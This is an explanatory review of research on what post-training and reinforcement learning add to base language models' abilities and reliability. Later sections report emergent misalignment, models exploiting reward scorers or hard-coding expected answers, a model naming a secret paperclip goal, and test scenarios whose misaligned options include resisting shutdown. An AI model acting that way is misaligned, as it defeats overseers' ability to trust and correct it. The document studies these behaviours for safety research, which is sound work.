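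The refusal rates also depend on the prompt. When Gemma 2's base version received requests in the chat version's usual format, it mostly repeated them or wrote nonsense. It gave sensible replies only after a small change to the labels that mark who is speaking. A slightly different format could therefore change the average refusal rate of 48%. Even at that rate, the base models failed to refuse about half the harmful requests.

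### How little post-training is enough

If base models already have many of an assistant's abilities and habits, a small amount of post-training might be enough to bring them out. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

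To test the hypothesis, they trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference training. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The set had about 750,000 tokens, while SFT for Olmo 3's larger reasoning model used about 60,000 times as many.

People compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did very well for a model with so little training, but each system gave only one answer per prompt.

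The team's smaller checks are more informative about dependability. LIMA failed to meet the requirements of 6 out of 50 prompts. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. One unsafe reply gave advice on drugging a neighbour's barking dog. The training examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations LIMA failed to follow a request within three exchanges.

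Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training data reduced its failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. A very small amount of data can fix a serious weakness if someone has noticed it and knows what a good reply looks like. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

More SFT is not always better, either. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary SFT, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. LoRA mostly changed the first few words of each sentence, and increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 brought no significant improvement. Ordinary SFT changed the models more and made their answers less factual.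 The wrong words in their mistakes often came from training examples on similar subjects. These results support the hypothesis for general questions, but the team excluded safety prompts and tested only single exchanges.

### Following instructions without instruction training

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the training to see which mattered. They compared the resulting models with Llama-2-7B after SFT on LIMA's examples. For each request in the AlpacaEval test, a language model judged which of two answers was better, with a correction for length. The untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time against the tuned model, where 50% would mean equal quality.

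They first trained the model on the answers without the requests. It could not learn from this data which answer belonged to which request, but its win rate rose to 43.3%. OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, improved by a similar amount, from 4.7% to 43.7%.

In a further test that could explain this, the researchers measured how often a model gives a higher probability to the right answer for a request than to a good answer for a different one. The untuned Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned model 77.4%. The untuned model could already match answers to requests, but it gave even higher probabilities to text that was not an answer, such as another request.

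Training on a single kind of task also helped. After training only on school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests, and after training only on poems it won 22.9%. Training on chess games did not help, because the model then responded to almost everything with chess moves.

In their most striking experiment, the researchers did no training at all. They wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token by a factor that the rules supplied:

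- The probability of ending the response rises steadily as the response gets longer.
- Fifteen words become more or less likely by fixed amounts. For example, "I", "We" and "Should" become less likely, because the base model often used them to begin mistaken refusals.
- Any token that has already appeared in the response becomes less likely.

With all three rules, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Dropping any one of them reduced it to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules contains information about what a request means, so the ability to understand requests must have come from the base model.

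But the adjusted model still lost about three-quarters of its comparisons, and its opponent was a small model post-trained on only about 1,000 examples. The researchers also chose the rules and their strengths by testing them on a separate set of requests, so some human selection replaced the missing training.

Win rates are a poor measure of dependability. Suppose one model is as good as another on 95% of requests but gives disastrous answers to the remaining 5%. If the judge splits the first group evenly, the first model still wins 47.5% of comparisons, which is more than the model trained only on answers won. Its win rate would be the same if its bad answers were only slightly worse than the other model's. AlpacaEval also used only one answer to each request, so it didn't test whether a model would do as well if the request were reworded.

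Based on their results, Hewitt and colleagues warn that a model trained only to write code or poems may well follow unrelated instructions too, which the company training it may not expect. They recommend testing such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

### Changing a small share of the words

Another way to measure the effect of post-training is to count the words it changes. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with their tuned versions one token at a time. The tuned model writes an answer, and at each position the base model predicts the next token from the same preceding text. Both models had the same first choice at most positions (77.7%, according to Hewitt and colleagues).

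That figure overstates how similar the models are, because the base model is given the tuned model's words to continue from at every step. On its own, it would soon write something different. If disagreements occurred at random, the two models would produce the same ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. The difficulty is knowing which moves to change, and how.

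*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* also introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt, including a few example exchanges, that goes before every request. URIAL significantly narrowed the gap between base and tuned models without further training.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small tuned model to guide a large base model. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The method relies on the base model being uncertain where a tuned model would pick a different token, which fits the evidence that base models are often well calibrated.

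For example, the researchers asked how many slices of apple three people ate in total if the first ate one slice, the second ate one more than the first, and the third ate one more than the second. On its own, the base version of Llama-2 70B added 1 + 1 + 1 to get 3, then began to repeat the question. With nudging, the small model's opening words led Llama to work step by step, and it got the right answer, 6.

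The table shows the average percentage scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large tuned model | Large base model with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

In most tests, the small model supplied only about 10% of the words. Using a larger model for the nudges made little difference, while using a larger base model improved the results substantially. This is good evidence that most of the ability came from the base model. It is not evidence that post-training is unnecessary, because the small model had been fully post-trained and nudging reuses that post-training in the base model.

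In one test, models had to work out which side of a coin was up after some people flipped it and others left it alone. The large tuned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models had acquired a tendency to answer, wrongly, that the chance was 50%, perhaps because people usually say that about coins. Nudging the base models raised the score from 38.3% to 57.4% for Llama-2 and from 11.3% to 42.7% for Gemma-2.

Fei and colleagues also tried a URIAL-style prompt with three examples on the same base models. It worked about as well as nudging for everyday requests but did worse on the 11 tests, averaging 47.6% for Llama-2, 59.8% for Gemma-2 and 16.2% for OLMo. The prompt made OLMo treat harmless questions as dangerous and refuse them, so it scored zero on the coin puzzle, compared with 22.4% without the prompt. A base model's score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a low score may only mean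 that nobody has found a good prompt yet.

The researchers leave open whether nudging would work for complicated, multi-part instructions or for problems such as hallucination. An occasional word from a small model could hardly supply a fact the large one lacks.

### Measuring post-training by the length of a program

"A small amount" of post-training can refer to few examples, few changed parameters or few changed words, and these are hard to compare. In February 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposed a common measure: the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model. In symbols,

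C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

where T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's parameters and P a program. On this definition, the hypothesis claims that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

The length of the program includes everything someone has to add to the model. If the program only prompts the model, its length is that of the compressed prompt and a few lines of code. A program can also contain new parameters for the model, or training examples that it uses to fine-tune the model before answering. The length excludes the model itself and standard software libraries.

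The team tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The main experiments used versions from before midtraining, so the instructions and worked solutions that developers add at that stage can't explain the results. On GSM8K, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, it reached 78.4%.

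Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints, the models needed programs of just over a megabyte to reach their best scores.

The last few percentage points can require a much larger program. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K before post-training was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a full new set of parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of only about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score of 67.6%.

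Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K to 82.8% and its best on IFEval from 49.6% to 70.5%. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought little further improvement for either SmolLM3 or Olmo 3, so users no longer have to find a long, well-chosen program to get the best performance from either model.

These lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which can involve training on a large dataset and keeping only a compact result. Post-training for both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so part of the improvement may come from practice for those particular tests.

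A more important limitation for reliability is that the target score is an average, so it doesn't show how consistent a program's answers are. A program that reaches 72% still gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

### Skills that keep improving

If post-training taught only style, its benefits should level off after a modest number of examples. Zhou and colleagues saw this for general requests. When they trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many examples from one source, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers hardly changed.

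*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found a different pattern when it measured whether answers were correct. Accuracy kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to a power law:

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each task and model family. With b = 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.26, so 50% would become 63%. The improvement was most regular on mathematics, coding and questions that require several steps of reasoning. It was less predictable on instruction following. The two results are compatible if a model learns an assistant's style quickly and continues to improve at harder skills for much longer. Pretraining still mattered, since better base models remained better throughout post-training.

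*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* responds that the hypothesis never required a few examples to produce the best possible score. A short program may reach a good score even if an excellent score takes a much longer one. This is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis. The paper doesn't set a limit for how short the program must be or how high the score, so almost any result could count as support. For someone who needs a dependable system, the difference between a good score and an excellent one matters most, and methods that use little training don't close that gap.

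Other critics have focused on reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained only a model's output layer, the final step that turns its internal calculations into word probabilities, and found that this was not enough for good results on GSM8K. They concluded that reasoning involves more than superficial knowledge. The program-length experiments weaken this argument, because other methods reached much higher scores with shorter programs. The poor results from retraining the output layer therefore do not show that the model lacked the ability to reason.

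*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models is in a small set of stylistic words, but argues that this may not hold for models trained to reason at length. Most experiments with very little post-training used older models that gave short answers. Many newer models are also trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which can raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

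## What reinforcement learning adds to a model's reliability

Outcome RL usually raises a model's pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it already found occasionally. Either would help someone who asks a question once. But if RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely, much of what looks like new skill is the model using skills it already had more reliably.

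In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after outcome RL, giving them hundreds of attempts at each problem. The mathematics experiments started from raw base models, while those on programming and on problems with images started from models that already had some post-training. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

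A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a starting model solves problems A and B in 5% of its attempts each. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, while its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one model's results on Minerva. After RL, the model became more consistent in both its successes and its failures, with more problems at a success rate near 100% or at zero, and fewer at 10% or 20%.

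A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through wrong reasoning, so the team read the base model's working on the hardest school-level problems it had solved, where fewer than 5% of its attempts were right. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained a valid solution. The base model also gave high probability to solutions written by the RL model, though the team checked this on only two problems. Unlike RL, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

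RL also left much of the starting model's potential unused. For all six RL methods the team compared, the RL model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and testers limit how many tokens it may use. An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, so a model can raise its pass@1 just by using fewer tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) separates this effect from RL's other effects. It compares 20 released RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from.

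All of those starting models had already learned to reason at length, largely from the output of stronger models, so none was a raw base model. The study therefore measures what RL adds to a reasoning model, and it offers little evidence about the difference between a reasoning model and a base model.

For a token limit B, pass@1 is the product of two rates:

pass@1(B) = fin(B) × acc(B)

Here fin(B) is the share of attempts that finish within the limit, and acc(B) is the share of finished attempts that are right. A change in pass@1 then splits into a finishing part, F, and a reliability part, P:

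F = [fin(RL) − fin(start)] × acc(RL)

P = fin(start) × [acc(RL) − acc(start)]

Suppose RL raises the finishing rate from 0.60 to 0.90 and the accuracy of finished attempts from 0.70 to 0.75. Pass@1 then rises from 0.42 to 0.675, a gain of 0.255. Finishing more attempts contributes 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225, and greater reliability on finished attempts contributes 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. This calculation applies the new accuracy to the additional finished attempts. With the old accuracy, finishing would contribute 0.21, so its share of the gain is between 82% and 88%.

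The third part, reach, covers problems that only one of the models can solve. Each model made eight attempts at each of n problems. Let U be the problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and let U′ be the same for the RL model. Then

reach = (1/n) × [Σ pass@1(RL) over U − Σ pass@1(start) over U′]

The subtraction is there because eight attempts can miss a problem that a model sometimes solves. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time. With reach included, F and P are calculated on the problems outside U, and the three parts add up exactly to the change in pass@1.

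The table shows the split, in percentage points, for five of the RL models on 300 physics problems. Each model could write answers up to the maximum length its developers allowed during RL training.

| RL model | Attempts finished, before and after RL | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 45% to 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 82% to 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
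| DeepMath | 94% to 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| QuestA | 98% to 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 98% to 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

ProRL v2 gained so much because its starting model often ran out of tokens before finishing a problem. Its negative reliability figure is misleading because the problems that only ProRL v2 finished were harder and lowered its average. On problems that both models finished, reliability rose by 2.3 points.

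Across the 20 models, differences in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in pass@1 at tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The starting models could close much of the gap with the RL models if given more tokens. Shan Yang selected problems where the RL models finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the RL models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. RL is still useful when tokens are expensive or users are waiting.

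Sixteen of the 20 starting models finished at least 93% of their physics attempts within the training limit. Reliability rose after RL training for all sixteen, by 3.2 points on average, while finishing more attempts added only 0.2 points. Most of the developers had used almost no physics in RL training, so the improvement carried over from mathematics to a related subject. The improvement was larger on competition mathematics, at about 8 points for starting models that finished at least 90% of their attempts.

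Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The study also examined 144 cases in which an RL model had solved a physics problem and its starting model had failed all eight attempts. Only five of these differences remained after further attempts or a close reading of the answers. In most of the other cases, the starting model found the answer when it had more attempts, or the two models' answers differed only in form.

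Another check suggests that RL made the model more reliable at using steps it could already produce. On a random sample of problems that the RL model got right more often, a language model identified 26 steps that determined whether an answer was right. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's attempts. For 17 of them, the starting model stated the step in its wrong attempts but did not carry it through.

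In 12 of the 40 sampled problems, the "right" and "wrong" answers differed only in form or grading, so part of the reliability gain may come from better formatting, although a more lenient grader reduced the gain by only about 8%. The definition of reach is also strict, excluding any problem on which the starting model left even one of its eight attempts unfinished. Problems that it never solved but sometimes left unfinished account for between a tenth and a third of the gain.

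"Reliability" here means the average accuracy of finished attempts, which does not show how consistently a model solves any one problem.

### Whether the starting model really overtakes

The claim that starting models outperform their RL-trained versions when given enough attempts rests on graphs in which the two models' pass@k curves cross. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) tests whether such crossings could be due to chance. The estimates for 100 and 101 attempts come from the same set of answers, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars at each point cannot establish a crossing. Yang instead draws one confidence band around the whole difference between the curves, and accepts a crossover only if the RL model is clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger number.

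This test covered nine public RL models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one crossover passed, and only narrowly, and none passed after a correction for testing nine models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. All four pairs of curves visibly crossed, but three of those crossings failed the test even without the correction.

A test that detects no crossover may have missed one. For one of the nine models, ProRL, Chen Yang calculates that the experiment had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size it estimated. Adding problems would raise that chance much more than adding attempts at the same ones.

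Token limits can also change the conclusion. The table compares one RL model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Starting model's attempts cut off | RL model's attempts cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported |

At the lowest limit, the starting model lost nearly a third of its attempts before it could answer, which hid the crossover.

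The cleanest comparison used 1,060 competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two RL models with 1.5 billion parameters beat the models they were trained from when given one attempt, but fell behind them when given 128. DeepScaleR went from 7.6 points ahead to 2.0 behind, and ProRL went from 11.4 ahead to 2.1 behind. Two RL models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss, so RL does not always lead to this reversal.

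### How RL makes some errors permanent

In each of the two smaller models, the losses came from just 33 of the 1,060 problems, which the starting model had solved at least once in 128 attempts and the RL model never solved. Without those problems, the crossover disappears. They were not simply the hardest problems. For example, the starting model solved each of two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

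More than 99% of the RL models' attempts at these 33 problems ended normally with a clearly marked answer, and over half gave the same wrong answer. Such errors are hard to catch because comparing two answers to the same question exposes mistakes only when wrong answers vary, and RL can remove that variation.

Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for how RL can make a model lose solutions it rarely finds. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong, and if it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 92% of its groups of eight contain no right answer. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before RL has rewarded it often enough.

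Zhou tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B. For problems that the base model failed in all eight trial attempts, Zhou replaced RL with training that kept the model's probabilities close to the base model's. Compared with ordinary RL, this improved both pass@1 and the number of problems solved with many attempts over three training runs.

Chen Yang also compared RL with SFT in a controlled experiment starting from a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 3,000 new problems, one of four RL versions raised pass@1 by 23 points, while SFT raised it by 12. All four RL versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. With 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the SFT version solved 24 more. Only one of the four RL crossovers passed the strict test.

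For someone who gets one answer, an extra 23 points matters far more than failing on about half a percent more of the problems after thousands of attempts. Those failures matter more to a developer who plans to use a checker to search through many attempts.

### Cases in which RL does extend what a model can solve

Some RL training has produced much larger gains in what a model can solve. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to turn programming problems written in English into formal specifications for the proof checker Lean. Before this training, it succeeded in 4.5% of single attempts. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 18.7%, and RL then raised it to 65.7%.

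RL seems to have done more than make existing solutions more frequent, since otherwise the SFT model should have caught up with enough attempts. The RL model solved 88.2% of the problems with eight attempts, while the SFT model solved 85.7% with 256. The share of problems solved cannot fall as attempts are added, so the RL model was ahead at every number of attempts from 8 to 256. With four attempts, it solved 84.3%, compared with 40.7% for the SFT model. Within 256 attempts, only the RL model solved 33 of the 300 test problems, and only the SFT model solved one other.

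The reward may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of six stages, such as compiling or passing the test cases. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing specifications, no attempt fully succeeded. The model would have learned nothing from these groups with an all-or-nothing reward, but partial credit still separated better attempts from worse ones in 88% of them. The model also practised repairing its own failed attempts with feedback. The result is evidence about what RL can do with a more informative reward, so it doesn't contradict the findings on rewards for final answers alone.

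Language-model judges helped decide both the reward and the test score, so the RL model could have learned to get specifications past the judges without making them correct. Experts confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications, which suggests that most of the gain is real but that about a tenth of accepted outputs were wrong. Single-attempt success also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate test that compares specifications with reference versions.

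Longer training may also help, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL across varied subjects lets a model solve problems that its starting model cannot. The later version, ProRL v2, produced two of the five confirmed new physics solutions in Shan Yang's study. Its reach would be 6.7 points if the count included problems on which the starting model left attempts unfinished. But ProRL was one of the two models that fell behind with many attempts in Chen Yang's cleanest test. Across the models in Shan Yang's study, the number of training steps did not predict reach.

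### Better answers from a base model without training

If RL mainly makes good solutions more frequent, a different way of drawing answers from a base model might do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) propose power sampling, which draws each complete answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability for x. They set α to 4, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

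A common alternative, low-temperature sampling, applies the power to one token at a time, which can give a different result. For example, a model might have two ways to begin a solution. Opening A leads to one solution with probability 0.40, and opening B leads to two solutions, each with probability 0.30. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.40⁴ and B by 0.60⁴, so it chooses B 84% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.40⁴ and B by 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴, so it chooses A 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours openings that lead to one highly probable solution over those that lead to many less probable ones.

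Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version, x′, in place of the old one, x, with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]}. Here q(x′ | x) is the chance of rewriting x as x′.
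4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats.

The program never checks whether an answer is right. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows how often a language model rated Qwen's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's on general requests.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (general requests) |
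|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| Outcome RL on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |

Power sampling produced 86% of RL's gain in mathematics and did better than RL in programming, which the RL training had not covered. Low temperature alone produced more than half of RL's gain in mathematics with no extra computation. On MATH500, a related model also kept the variety of its answers under power sampling. With many attempts at each problem, it solved as many problems as it did with ordinary sampling, while its RL version solved fewer.

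The largest advantage over RL that Karan and Du report for power sampling is almost 60 points, in programming. This is less impressive than it sounds, because RL on mathematics had lowered the programming score of the model they used, the instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Power sampling also requires extra computation for every answer, while RL requires it only once, during training. On average, power sampling generates N × T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T the length of the answer and B the block size. For the 679-token answers in the experiment, that is 10 × 679/(4 × 192), or 8.84 times as many. The multiplier grows with the length of the answer, so with the same settings, an answer of 10,000 tokens, a typical length for Olmo 3's attempts during RL, would require about 130 times as many.

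Later methods are more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls the original method too slow to be practical and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) saves computation by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on harder problems, taken from AIME. On the 2024 and 2025 exams, it was no better overall than always choosing the most probable next token. It also made long answers less stable, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Outcome RL, by contrast, raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%.

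The same researchers then let the base model write and substituted the RL model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on AIME. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, alone recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the base model with the RL model's substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL model alone solved 61.4%.

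The base model could therefore write nearly all of a successful solution, but it needed help at a few decisive points. Strengthening its own preferences did not provide that help. The combined system still needs the RL training because it runs both models at every step.

### From checkable answers to conduct

Nearly all these experiments used problems whose answers a program could check. AlpacaEval is an exception, but it does not test honesty or restraint. None of the studies measured whether RL makes good conduct more consistent.

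Pass@k is also the wrong measure for conduct. Deleting a database in one of 256 tasks is a disaster that good behavior in the other 255 does not make up for. A model that declines a harmful request half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% for refusing, but it refuses all eight times in only 0.4% of cases. Evidence that a base model can behave well therefore gives very little reason to rely on it.

Power sampling strengthens whatever the base model is most likely to do, which is a problem when that behavior is wrong. In mathematics, the most likely answer is often right. But suppose a model chooses between one honest and one dishonest reply. If the dishonest reply has a probability of 10%, power sampling with α = 4 reduces that probability to about 0.02%. If the probability is 70%, power sampling raises it to 97%.

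RL can favour an uncommon but better response if the scorer rates it higher. Scorers are easier to exploit when they judge something less definite than a final answer. In a small experiment, Shan Yang rewarded a model for setting up physics problems correctly, but the model learned to exploit the scorer instead. Wang and colleagues had to give zero reward to programs that hard-coded the expected answers. If a scorer doesn't detect a bad habit, RL can make that habit consistent, just as it does with right answers.

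## Shaping behaviour during pretraining

Reinforcement learning makes some of a base model's habits more common and others rarer, so a developer might do better to start with a base model whose habits are already good. Changing the text the model learns from is one way to do this, and one thing people mean by making a system correct from the start. This approach suits behaviour better than isolated facts such as birthdays, because documents can show how an honest assistant acts in many situations, and the model may extend the pattern to new ones.

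### The persona selection model

Much of this work relies on the idea that pretraining teaches a model to imitate personas, which are consistent speakers with their own traits and values. A model can predict the next line of a story or a forum argument more accurately if it keeps track of the speaker's aims, knowledge and temper. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to imitate a huge range of personas during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They work at Anthropic and credit the idea to several earlier writers.

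The theory predicts that training a model on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests went on to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who quietly puts security holes in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious. If the training requests openly ask for insecure code, writing it is not a sign of malice, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear.

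Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern of internal activity in a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. Turning this pattern up or down strengthened or weakened the misbehaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

In a cruder test, Anthropic wrote the start of a sentence in which Claude Opus 4 mentioned having a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Claude's post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it probably came from stories and essays about AI.

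Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. Reinforcement learning alone can produce a system that pursues goals, as it did with programs that learned chess and Go without human examples, so enough of it might give a language model aims that no character in its training text has. The theory is also hard to refute. When a model asserts that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few people would make, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the model's lack of skill in portraying the Assistant. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for many kinds of unhuman behaviour.

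If the theory is roughly correct, a developer can improve an assistant by adding better characters to the pretraining text.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that the web's many accounts of deceptive or power-hungry AIs lead a base model to expect the same behaviour from any AI assistant. They tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They call the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model expects from an assistant the model's alignment prior.

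Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. A run took about 20,000 processor-hours, compared with more than a million for the larger Olmo 3 base model.

One model trained on the unfiltered text. For another, a filter removed most documents about AI, along with documents about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with more of the remaining text. The other two models trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs misbehaving, and the other's showed AIs acting well when the stakes were high. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science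 fiction.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two actions each. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The misaligned action always offers something useful for many goals, such as resources or protection from shutdown. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the team had generated synthetic documents about similar situations, with about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

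| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% scores are close to chance. They are weak evidence that a model gets bad values from ordinary web text, or even from a large number of stories about bad AIs. The filtered model's lower score does suggest that ordinary text about AI weakens a model's preference for the aligned action.

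The good examples had a much clearer effect. The 6% score shows that the model had not just memorised answers to the questions its documents covered. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same style, so the new questions were fairly similar to the old ones.

Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of AIs in high-stakes situations. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and explain why it chooses the aligned one.

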